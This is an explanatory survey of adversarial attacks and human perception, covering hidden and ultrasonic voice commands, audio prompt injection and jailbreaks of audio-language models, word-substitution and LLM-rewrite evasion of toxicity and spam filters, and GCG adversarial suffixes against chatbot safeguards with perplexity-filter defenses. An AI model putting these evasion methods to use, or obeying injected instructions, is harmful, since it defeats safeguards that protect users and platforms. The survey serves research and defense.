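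*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) replayed such commands and found newer recognizers more resistant to them, partly because designers make assistants less sensitive to noisy audio to prevent accidental activation. The commands also averaged above 0.5 on a standard measure of intelligibility, so people might have made out some of the words. A different approach uses clearly spoken nonsense. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) found made-up words that triggered commands, although no listener heard a command in them.

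### A small change to a clean recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, brought the norm bound from images to sound. They started with an existing recording and added a perturbation that made DeepSpeech, a neural speech recognizer, transcribe a sentence of their choice. The observer is now someone who hears the recording and should notice only the original. The constraint compares the loudest point of the perturbation δ with the loudest point of the recording x, in decibels:

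20 log₁₀(max |δ| / max |x|)

The perturbation's peak is measured in decibels relative to the recording's, using the L∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. The attack succeeded on every recording and target sentence tested, with an average perturbation of −31 dB, or about 1/35 of the recording's peak. The paper compares this to the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Making the recognizer hear speech in classical music took a larger change, −20 dB on average. Making it hear nothing when somebody was speaking took a smaller one, below −45 dB.

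Carlini and Wagner believed that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible and invited readers to listen for themselves. When other researchers later played such recordings to online participants, 66% reported background noise, compared with 19% for the originals. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) tested a different attack, which succeeded 87% of the time against a speech classifier without access to its internals. The added noise did not change listeners' perception of the clip in 89% of cases. That result looks more favorable to the attacker, but people can hear a faint hiss and still recognize the same word, so a test of what was said is easier to pass than a test for noise.

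### How one sound masks another

Sound engineers already had a better model of what people hear. The *hearing threshold*, the level at which a sound becomes just audible, depends on the sound's frequency and on what else is playing. A loud tone raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, so a second tone that would be audible in silence becomes inaudible. This effect is called *psychoacoustic masking*. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a 60 dB tone at 1 kHz, which raises the threshold most around 1 kHz and less further away. MP3 compression uses masking to save space by discarding detail that louder sounds would cover. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where to add sound that would be covered.

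Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate the threshold as follows:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows, because speech changes quickly, and measure the power at each frequency in each window.
2. Find the *maskers*, which are peaks that would be audible in silence and are the loudest sound in their neighborhood of frequencies.
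3. Give each masker a raised threshold that slopes away on both sides of its frequency.
4. Combine these with the threshold in silence to get one limit, θ(k), for each frequency band k.

The search for a perturbation then includes a penalty for anything above that limit. If p(k) is the perturbation's power in band k, in decibels, the penalty for a window is:

average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

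The penalty is zero if the perturbation stays below the threshold in every band. Otherwise only the excess counts.

A norm bound allows the same size of change throughout the recording. A small change may be audible as hiss during a pause, while a much larger one at the right frequencies could go unheard during a loud vowel. Qin and colleagues therefore removed the limit on the perturbation's peak in the final stage of their search. Total noise energy is also a poor guide to what listeners notice. In Schönherr and colleagues' experiments, the setting that followed the hearing thresholds most strictly added more noise energy than a looser one, yet listeners rated it slightly higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant.

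This attack again assumes that someone hears the recording, but it limits the changes using thresholds of human hearing. Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and succeeded in up to 98% of cases. They asked 22 people in a soundproof room to transcribe original and altered recordings over headphones. The error rate was 12.6% for both, and nobody picked up the hidden sentences. In a second test, 27 people compared altered clips with the originals. They usually rated the originals higher, but they clearly preferred the threshold-based versions to ones made without hearing thresholds. For one recording of birdsong, many rated the threshold-based versions about as highly as the original.

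Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a neural recognizer, and succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. They then gave 80 online participants one of three listening tasks, excluding three people who failed control questions.

| What participants reported | Original recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Preferred the original when comparing the two | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
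| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The single-clip task is closest to a real attack because the listener has no original for comparison. In that task, the masked attack was not significantly different from clean audio. When people heard the attack alongside the original, they noticed a change more often than chance would predict. They also wore headphones and could replay the clips. The attack can therefore fairly be called imperceptible to a listener who hears the clip once, but not to one who has the original.

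### Sound outside human hearing

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent commands as ultrasound, above the roughly 20 kHz limit of human hearing. The observer may be right next to the device, because the attack only requires that the loudspeaker emit nothing audible. The command itself can therefore be as clear as the attacker likes.

The attack depends on a flaw in microphones. An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal proportional to the incoming sound s, but a real one adds a small part proportional to its square:

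output = A·s + B·s²

Squaring a mixture of two tones creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 20 and 22 kHz, for example, produce one at 2 kHz inside the device, although nobody in the room hears it. A voice signal carried on ultrasound returns to its normal frequencies in the same way. The device then filters out the ultrasound, as designed, and the recognizer receives an ordinary command.

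Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices, from phones and an Amazon Echo to a car, with seven recognition systems, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. Its maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimeters across devices. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) attacked an Android phone and an Echo from 2 to 3 meters away. Neither attack required any knowledge of how to fool a neural network. Zhang and colleagues challenge what they consider a common belief among designers, that an attacker has to use audible speech and that an alert user will notice.

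The researchers relied on the known range of human hearing rather than a listening test, and avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can still hear them. However, when they used an ordinary smartphone as the transmitter, some settings leaked audible sound that resembled crickets.

### Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones

Many of these results came from audio files fed directly to a recognizer. Playing a file aloud changes the signal because a loudspeaker cannot move fast enough to reproduce sharp spikes, the room adds echoes, and the microphone adds noise and distortion. Carlini and colleagues had to play and record their white noise-like commands repeatedly during the search, and one took 32 hours to make. The finished file could be reused, but only on the same loudspeaker.

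Small perturbations are more fragile. Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when played over the air, and a little random noise broke them even as files. Qin and colleagues' masked recordings also failed completely in simulated rooms. Qin's team then searched for perturbations that worked across many simulated rooms, which raised the success rate to 63%, but every participant in the single-clip task now heard noise. Masking these perturbations reduced the share of participants who heard noise to 83%, compared with 6% for clean recordings, but lowered the success rate to 50%. The team did not get the attack to work in a real room.

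Echoes in a room stop the recognizer from making the intended mistake, and a perturbation strong enough to work despite them exceeds the masking threshold. The speech still masks much the same sounds, because echoes change the speech and the perturbation by roughly the same factor at each frequency.

Ultrasound attacks need a physical microphone because they rely on its distortion to turn the signal into speech, and this distortion varies between microphones. Background noise also makes the attacks less reliable. An Apple Watch recognized the inaudible command "turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. The attacker can increase the volume to reach further, but *Light Commands* (2020), a paper on sending commands to microphones with lasers, points out that loudspeakers have the same kind of distortion. At high power,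 the loudspeaker itself starts to play the hidden command audibly.

### Whether anyone is listening

Hiding a command is only worth the effort if somebody would otherwise notice and object. Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who hides a command in an innocent-sounding voicemail or television advertisement to trick a voice assistant into unlocking a security system or buying something. The disguise matters only if somebody is in the room and listening, and the device does not confirm the command aloud.

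If the room is empty, a plainly spoken command works as well as a hidden one. If the device replies that it has placed an order, the owner learns of the attack even if the command was well disguised. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't mind the reply would probably not mind a suspicious sound either, which puts many versions of this attack in their unconstrained category. Schönherr and colleagues mention a real precedent for undisguised commands, television commercials in which ordinary speech caused Amazon devices to react to a purchase command.

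The argument is strongest for actions that the owner can undo, such as a purchase. A spoken reply is less useful if the command has already opened a door. The reply also tells the owner what the device did but not where the command came from, so a disguise may still keep the attacker from being traced. The owner may not hear the reply at all, since Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could first use hidden commands to turn the volume down and dim the screen. Their threat model includes phones in pockets or on the far side of a desk, where the owner is present but not paying attention to the device, and this is probably where a truly inaudible command is most useful to an attacker.

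If an attacker does need a disguise, it is unclear whether a short burst of noise is more suspicious than altered music. Schönherr and colleagues think unintelligible noise could alert a thoughtful listener, so they recommend music or birdsong, which also hides perturbations better than speech does. They give the example of an elevator, where people expect music. In a quiet bedroom, though, music that starts by itself would attract more attention than a brief crackle. Gilmer and colleagues likewise say the answer depends on the surroundings.

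The listening tests do not settle this. Most workers did not try to transcribe the noise, which suggests that they did not take it for speech, but they might still have wondered why their phone was hissing. Participants who detected a trace of static in a clip might have ignored it on the radio. A more useful experiment would play both kinds of sound to people who are busy with something else and count how many investigate.

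### Language models that listen

Older attacks had to produce an exact transcript, which the assistant matched to a command. Newer language models take in sound directly and can answer questions about it or use tools, so an attacker can aim for a type of behavior instead of a particular sentence. Research from 2026 makes very different assumptions about who is listening.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) studies prompt injection against voice agents while the user is speaking. The attacker adds a signal to the user's voice and the sounds of the room. Because the scenario includes a listener, the paper rejects simple synthetic speech, which people would easily notice and which also works poorly in complex acoustic environments. The paper describes the added signal as imperceptible, but also says that the combined sound should pass for harmless noise. These are different requirements, and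 testing the second would require asking listeners whether the sound seemed suspicious.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in audio that the model processes for a user. In one illustration, the user asks for a transcript and the model responds with an instruction to delete all emails. The user may have listened to the clip beforehand, so the attacker again has a reason to hide the change. If the clip reaches the model as a file, the change also doesn't have to survive being played through a loudspeaker in a room, which defeated many earlier perturbations.

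Users who jailbreak a model don't need to hide the attack from other listeners. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) varies the delivery style of a synthetic voice. Adding this variation to AdvWave, an earlier audio attack, raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o Realtime from 87% to 96.33% on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It also helped against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have replaced both, so these results are weak evidence about current products, but they show that an effective audio attack can be clearly audible speech.

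*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on ten open-source models. Trying many acoustic variations of a request and keeping the most successful one exposed severe weaknesses. Putting the request into a story was also effective and added little delay. A developer who tests only for faint noise would miss both kinds of attack.

### What the defenses assume

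Filters usually assume that an attack is more fragile than normal speech. Carlini and colleagues deleted a random 8% of the samples in each recording. Recognition of distorted commands fell from 41.74% to 26.6%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by only about 1%. Deleting 20% reduced recognition of distorted commands to 7.49%, but also reduced accuracy on normal speech by about 14%. They also trained a classifier that caught 99.8% of distorted commands made without knowledge of the recognizer. It caught only 69.3% of commands made with that knowledge, a type that was not in its training data.

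An attacker who expects a filter can prepare for it. Carlini and Wagner made their perturbations survive random noise by making them about 10 dB louder, and MP3 compression by making them about 15 dB louder (roughly three and six times the amplitude). Schönherr and colleagues tried MP3 compression against their own attack and found that it garbled the hidden sentence but did not restore the original transcript. They suspect that training a recognizer on compressed audio would push attacks into the audible range without removing the weakness. This would help mainly when someone is close enough to hear the attack.

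Resampling a recording at a lower rate removes its highest frequencies, but this does not stop ultrasonic commands because the microphone has already moved them into the normal range of speech. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound, and report that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted their commands well. Their software detector, which looks for distortions left by the conversion, classified all 14 test recordings correctly, an encouraging result from a very small test. According to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a later method called EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy, relying on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound. These defenses do not rely on the user noticing an attack, but they cover only ultrasound.

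Speaker checks assume that the attacker's voice differs from the user's. Zhang and colleagues report that Siri checked the speaker only for the wake phrase and then accepted commands from anyone. Carlini and colleagues cite work that imitated a public figure's voice from ten minutes of speech. A speaker check cannot stop a jailbreak, because the person speaking is the authorized user. It may also fail to block a signal added to the user's own speech, because the user's voice is present.

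Spoken confirmation depends less on how an attack sounds, because the user only has to notice an action they didn't request. But the user must be present and paying attention. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could hardly cancel out a device's warning beep, but expected people to get used to it and stop listening. If the device always accepts the same answer, the attacker can include that answer in the hidden command. A random spoken puzzle would be harder to anticipate, but by 2016 speech recognition could solve more than half of the puzzles from one commercial system and more than two-thirds from another.

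*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* includes a defense that does not assume that people can or cannot hear the attack. It shows the model examples of normal and hijacked responses and tells it to ignore injected instructions. The warning sign is a mismatch between the user's request and the response, which can occur whether the injected instruction was a whisper, a hiss or a clear voice. However, Feng and colleagues found that current defenses against audio jailbreaks increase robustness but make models less usable for harmless requests.

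## Word changes meant to escape a human reader

An attacker can shrink a change to an image or a recording until nobody notices it, but can't do the same with text. A pixel can be made one brightness level darker, while no word is one small step away from "good". The attacker has to use a different word or letter, which anyone comparing the two versions can see (except for characters that a screen doesn't display, which are a separate problem). Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Morris, Lifland and colleagues therefore asked in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) what an adversarial example in text could be if an indistinguishable change is impossible.

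Many researchers kept the requirement anyway. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, concludes that practical attacks need changes that people cannot perceive and that preserve grammar and meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also treats imperceptibility as necessary. Most of this work concerns text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and legitimate email, or positive and negative reviews.

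### Two meanings of "imperceptible"

A change to a text is *visually* imperceptible if readers don't notice the changed characters, as when they skim past a typo. It is *semantically* imperceptible if the new text means the same as the old one, even if the wording is quite different. Early attacks mostly limited the visible change, for instance by capping the number of edits, and later ones were designed to limit the change in meaning.

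A changed text can pass as unaltered without keeping its original meaning, or the reverse. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" differs from Shakespeare's line by one word but means something else. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect tampering because Shakespeare never used "gonna". Both examples come from Morris and colleagues, who adapted Gilmer and colleagues' constraints on attackers to text. They list four things an attacker may need: the same meaning, correct grammar, mostly the same characters, and no sign that anyone has modified the text.

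Few attackers need all four. Someone disguising a plagiarized paper needs good grammar. Someone distributing an illegal PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the PDF's readers, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match, don't mind the changes. Suspicion also depends on context, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

Preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct label, but not always. If a classifier has to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

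### How a synonym attack chooses words

The best-known attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms. TextFooler, from 2019, ranks words by their importance to the classifier's decision, then replaces them one by one until the decision changes. GeneticAttack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), keeps a group of altered versions and develops the most promising ones. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits on wording, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often but needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

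Sometimes an attacker can fool a classifier with a change that a reader could easily miss. One movie reviewer advised people to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made a classifier label the review positive.

Both attacks look for replacements in a word *embedding*, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then need to check whether the new text would still pass for the original. Asking people about every candidate would be slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic measures. *Edit distance* counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Embedding similarity compares the numerical representations of two words or two sentences, with 1 for a perfect match. A grammar checker can reject candidates that introduce grammatical errors.

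An attack that uses sentence similarity counts an altered text x′ as a success if it meets two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here F is the classifier, S is the similarity score and ε is the lowest score the attack accepts. This threshold resembles the norm bound for images, but S comes from another language model, which can also be wrong. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020), an attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and a common similarity model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scored the pair at 0.93. The classifier had to judge whether the sentence followed from another about two seated men. It correctly changed its answer, but a typical attack would have counted the change as an error.

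Morris measured how often similarity models fail to detect a change in meaning by swapping words for their antonyms and checking whether the similarity score stayed high. At any given similarity threshold, attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as these antonym swaps got past the similarity models. Mistakenly high similarity scores therefore explain some reported successes, but probably not most.

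Similarity scores can also be too low. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) rewrote a spam text message as a polite billing notice that asked the recipient to call the same number. The new message served the spammer's purpose at least as well, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the pair a similarity score of only 0.29. It gave 0.82 to two sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other calling it a complete failure.

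### What readers noticed

GeneticAttack's designers ran a human study and reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues objected that asking about similarity is a poor test, because people may call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler, which in one review changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70.

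An automatic grammar checker found that 38% of the perturbations introduced errors, including some that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Readers shown a shuffled mix of real reviews and TextFooler's versions told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by adding the grammar checker and raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences. They took both thresholds from human ratings. People now agreed on average that the meaning survived, and their accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell to 58.8%. But the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, and on short movie reviews it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Dropping the grammar checker raised that last figure only to 11.6%, while dropping the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%. Much of the original success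 therefore seems to have come from replacements that weren't really synonyms.

Adding 7,382 of TextFooler's examples to a classifier's training data slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary reviews and did not make it significantly more robust. TextAttack is a widely used library of such attacks. Its documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples* now warns users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of quality and recommends thresholds based on human evaluation.

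In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger test. They asked 378 adults to judge more than 3,000 texts, both originals and versions altered by one of nine attacks. All were reviews of films or businesses, at most 50 words long.

| Readers' judgment | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct label, positive or negative | 88.78% | 71.86% |
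| Called the text computer-altered | 21.43% | 60.33% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

If people give an altered review a different label, the attack may have changed the review's meaning, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. Readers gave the correct label to only 55.4% of the reviews altered by BAE and by CLARE, little better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model that predicts a missing word from its context, and a word that fits the sentence can easily mean the opposite of the one it replaces. BAE's reviews still aroused less suspicion than most, at 50.6%, so a review can sound fairly natural even after losing its original meaning. FGA did better on both measures, with 84.2% correct labels and 46.5% suspicion, but it changed at most 20% of the words, while most of the other attacks could change up to 40%.

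Readers also had to find the changed words. They identified 45.28% of them in texts they had already called computer-altered, and 52.38% in another part of the questionnaire that gave the exact number to look for. The second figure is about twice what random picks would have achieved, because the attacks in that part had changed roughly a quarter of the words on average.

The claim that grammar has no bearing on suspicion is doubtful, because the result behind it may be reversed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0%). However, the questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the true result is the reverse. The figures for individual attacks fit this explanation. CLARE had the most reported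 errors in this part of the study, but the fewest added errors when people compared its texts with the originals.

### How the questionnaire may have raised suspicion

The questionnaire began by describing computer-altered text as text in which a program has replaced some words. Participants then judged ten reviews, half of them altered. For each, they answered questions about grammar and clarity before choosing between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". Participants therefore knew what to look for, and the questions drew their attention to flaws. Someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant would be more likely to assume that odd wording came from a writer who was rushed or using a second language.

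Participants called 21.43% of untouched reviews computer-altered, which gives some idea of the effect of framing. Framing alone cannot explain why they said the same of 60.33% of altered reviews, almost three times the rate, since both kinds appeared in the same questionnaire. On an even mix of the two, participants would be right about 69% of the time, almost the same as in Morris and colleagues' test. People who are looking for altered text can therefore recognize it fairly often, but the 60.33% probably overstates how many would notice it in everyday reading. The selection of texts may also have raised that figure, because the researchers spread their sample across different amounts of change, and suspicion rose with the share of words changed.

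The result on correct labels depends less on the framing, because participants only had to say whether a review was positive or negative. It is also the more serious problem for these attacks, because readers may still act on a message they find odd, but if they misunderstand it, they won't receive what the attacker wanted to convey.

### Whether the attacker needs to hide the change

Dyrmishi and colleagues want researchers to treat human perception as a main criterion of an attack's success. They argue that hate speech, spam and fake news are meant for people, so an attack has failed if the altered message no longer offends or persuades anyone, even if it got past the filter.

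*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and convey the abuse, and that neither goal requires a hidden change. It therefore ranks small changes and good writing below fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and needing few attempts. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) warns that unnatural texts can be a poor guide to realistic use, but likewise makes an exception for attackers who spread abuse or fake news, because they have a motive to search for rare inputs that work.

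Both sides require an attack to preserve the text's meaning, and both found that word substitution often destroys it. They disagree about whether the text must also look natural. The question stayed open partly because researchers rarely tested attacks on harmful text. Chen and colleagues list 11 earlier attack papers, only three of which used hate speech or fake news. Most used reviews, where nobody has an obvious reason to evade the classifier.

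Chen and colleagues compared five published attacks with their own method, ROCKET, which imitates the crude, visible edits that people make on social media. Three annotators scored how much of the abusive meaning survived, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). The researchers also tested a defense that finds substituted words by comparing how common the old and new words are.

| Attack | Type of change | Success on abusive tweets | Abusive meaning kept (0–2) | Detected by the defense |
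|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 10.4% | 0.87 | 86.0% |
| PWWS | Words | 9.9% | 0.94 | 89.8% |
| SememePSO | Words | 66.9% | 0.69 | 83.2% |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 56.8% | 0.35 | 33.5% |
| DeepWordBug, light | Spelling | 56.4% | 1.45 | 12.5% |
| DeepWordBug, heavy | Spelling | 85.4% | 1.03 | 1.4% |
| ROCKET | Crude visible edits | 72.4% | 1.98 | 30.0% |

The meaning scores also cover a second collection of toxic comments, so the columns don't describe exactly the same texts. Even so, BERT-Attack got more than half of the tweets past the classifier but left little abuse in them, while the crude edits kept almost all of it. PWWS changed a vulgar joke about a toaster into one about a "wassailer". The defense detected most of the changes made by three of the four word-substitution attacks but few of the misspellings, so it would protect a platform best against the attacks that abusers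 have the least reason to use.

Hate speech best supports Chen and colleagues' view. The abuser wants the target to recognize the insult, and odd spelling does not make it less hurtful. The abuser may also want to avoid human moderators, but natural wording doesn't help much, because a moderator who understands the insult can remove it anyway.

A spam advertisement only has to stay readable, but a message that pretends to come from a bank has to look genuine, and clumsy vocabulary may reveal that it is fake. Spam was the hardest category to attack. None of the methods got more than 6.5% of messages past the classifier on either of two collections of spam email.

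Dyrmishi and colleagues' view fits fake news better, because readers have to believe the story. They discuss an altered article that fooled detectors but contained absurd names for people and places, which would ruin its credibility. Chen and colleagues concede that both fake news and spam work better when they read naturally. But readers of fake news, like users who see a doctored photograph, have no original to compare it with, so even here the attacker needs believable text more than a small change.

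### Rewrites by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole message, which avoids the strange vocabulary that exposed many synonym attacks. Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both since superseded, to rewrite harmful texts so that a language model acting as a filter would no longer flag them. When GPT-4o was both the rewriter and the filter, the more elaborate of their two methods succeeded on 97% of hateful or offensive tweets, 75% of toxic comments, 65% of false political claims and about half of the spam. A perplexity filter set to flag at most 1% of ordinary texts missed more than 95% of these rewrites, as did a language model instructed to look for tampering.

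Sultana and colleagues describe the rewrites as natural-looking, but they used a language model, not human readers, to score how similar the rewrites were to the originals. The results therefore show that automatic filters missed the rewrites, but are much weaker evidence of whether people would.

The researchers also found, when they inspected the rewrites, that many had lost some of the harmful content. A profane attack on a Wikipedia editor became a firm but polite complaint, and a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became the weaker claim that he had supported it. Readers might see nothing wrong with these texts partly because the texts are less harmful. A filter that lets a polite complaint through has arguably made no mistake, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how easily someone could spread actual hate speech.

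Better checks can separate such cases from real failures. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing attacks on toxicity filters often produce invalid or ambiguous examples, and it combines automatic and human checks to remove them. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses Chen and colleagues' collection of harmful texts but still relies on automatic measures of quality, namely sentence similarity, perplexity and the number of new grammar errors. These measures can conflict. On toxic comments, Chen and colleagues' crude edits added about 45 grammar errors per text, yet perplexity fell, which would normally suggest more fluent writing.

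The spam rewrites are more worrying than the softened insults. They often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, but a spammer could easily put the real ones back. The billing notice kept its phone number and looked more legitimate than the original message. Readers in the earlier studies spotted altered reviews by their clumsy word substitutions, so their success is little reason to expect the recipient of such a notice to be suspicious.

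## Nonsense suffixes and perplexity filters

Readers could often spot a synonym attack by its clumsy wording. The best-known automated attack on chatbots produced far stranger text. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added strings of apparent nonsense, called *adversarial suffixes*, to the end of harmful requests. Chatbots that normally refused those requests then often answered them.

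Language models assign these strings extremely low probabilities, which a program can measure. Within about two months, two teams had shown that a filter based on this measurement caught nearly every such suffix. The filter did little against readable attacks, which some attackers were already writing.

### How the search produced gibberish

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Zou and colleagues left the user's request unchanged and had a program choose 20 tokens to add after it. The program looked for tokens that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to give the answer. At each of 500 steps, the program used the model's internals to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tested a batch of them and kept the best. This search is called Greedy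 Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

The program scored a suffix only by its effect on the start of the reply, so bad grammar carried no penalty. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and hardly any of them make sense. A search that doesn't select for readable text will therefore usually end in gibberish.

The researchers optimized each suffix on 25 harmful requests and on two or four open models at once. The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. At least one suffix succeeded on 86.6% of 388 other requests against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 66.0% against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% against Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of these four models, all now obsolete, complied with more than 8% of the requests.

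Zou and colleagues told the companies about their findings before publication, and developers could easily block the published strings. But anyone could run the program again to generate new ones, so defenders needed to find a property shared by all its output.

### Why invisibility did not matter

Image research used a norm bound to keep attacks small, so that the altered picture would still look normal to people. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) argued that this makes little sense for chatbots. Nobody checks what users type, so an attacker gains little by hiding the attack. The attack's size is limited only by how much text the model can take in, and that limit is usually too high to constrain the attacker.

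"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" proposes limiting the attacker's computing instead of the attack's perceptibility, and measures computing by how many times the attacker may run the model. Its experiments allowed 513,000 runs, the same number Zou and colleagues had used. It estimates that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computing as an attack on an image classifier. A single calculation can be enough to attack an image, while GCG has to test thousands of token swaps. A defense that made this search take ten times as much computing might deter some attackers even if others could eventually break it.

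However, a limit on computing goes out of date when someone finds a search that needs less. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) describes a method that finds eight suffixes in about two minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the original GCG search took about five hours to find one. The method needs about 17 times less computing than even a newer, faster version of GCG.

Jain and colleagues were right that people do not read the prompts, but a program can check them. The perplexity filter they went on to test does this, which gives attackers a reason to care how their text looks.

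### What perplexity measures

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. The *surprise* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, in units called nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats. At 9 nats, the probability is only about 1 in 8,100. *Perplexity* averages the surprise over all n tokens of a text x, then reverses the logarithm:

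PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A filter computes the perplexity of each prompt and blocks any prompt above a threshold. The model it uses can be much smaller than the chatbot. Several teams have used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

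| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

The second sentence means the opposite of the first, but its perplexity is less than twice as high. The third contains a typo that doesn't change the meaning, and its perplexity is almost eight times as high. The paper therefore warns against using perplexity to judge whether people would notice a change. The example also shows that perplexity filters measure how unusual the wording is, which is a poor guide to the writer's intent. A harmful request in plain English can easily score lower than a friendly message with a spelling mistake.

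A second problem comes from the averaging. Suppose a prompt has 500 ordinary tokens with a surprise of 3 nats each, followed by 25 odd ones with a surprise of 9 (these numbers are invented). The average surprise is

(500 × 3 + 25 × 9) / 525 ≈ 3.29

and the perplexity is exp(3.29), or about 27. Without the odd tokens it would be about 20. A threshold low enough to catch this difference would also block a lot of normal writing. If the filter looked only at the 25 odd tokens, it would find a perplexity of exp(9), or about 8,100. The length of the ordinary text makes a large difference too. If the same 25 odd tokens followed only 25 ordinary ones, the perplexity of the whole prompt would be about 400.

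A *windowed* filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches of the prompt and blocking the prompt if any stretch scores too high. Jain and colleagues cut prompts into blocks of ten tokens. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, moved a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time, so that the filter would not miss an odd stretch because it was split between two blocks. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* classifies individual tokens, using their context as well as their probability.

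### Catching the known suffixes

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests, so every request passed when it had no suffix. This was deliberate, since the filter only had to detect the suffix and the chatbot could refuse the request itself. On five small open models, the filter caught essentially all of the GCG suffixes. The plain version of the filter let through 1% on one model and none on the others.

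Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, made about 1,400 attack prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest were above 200, except for some that still contained only the search's starting placeholder, which the researchers did not count as attacks.

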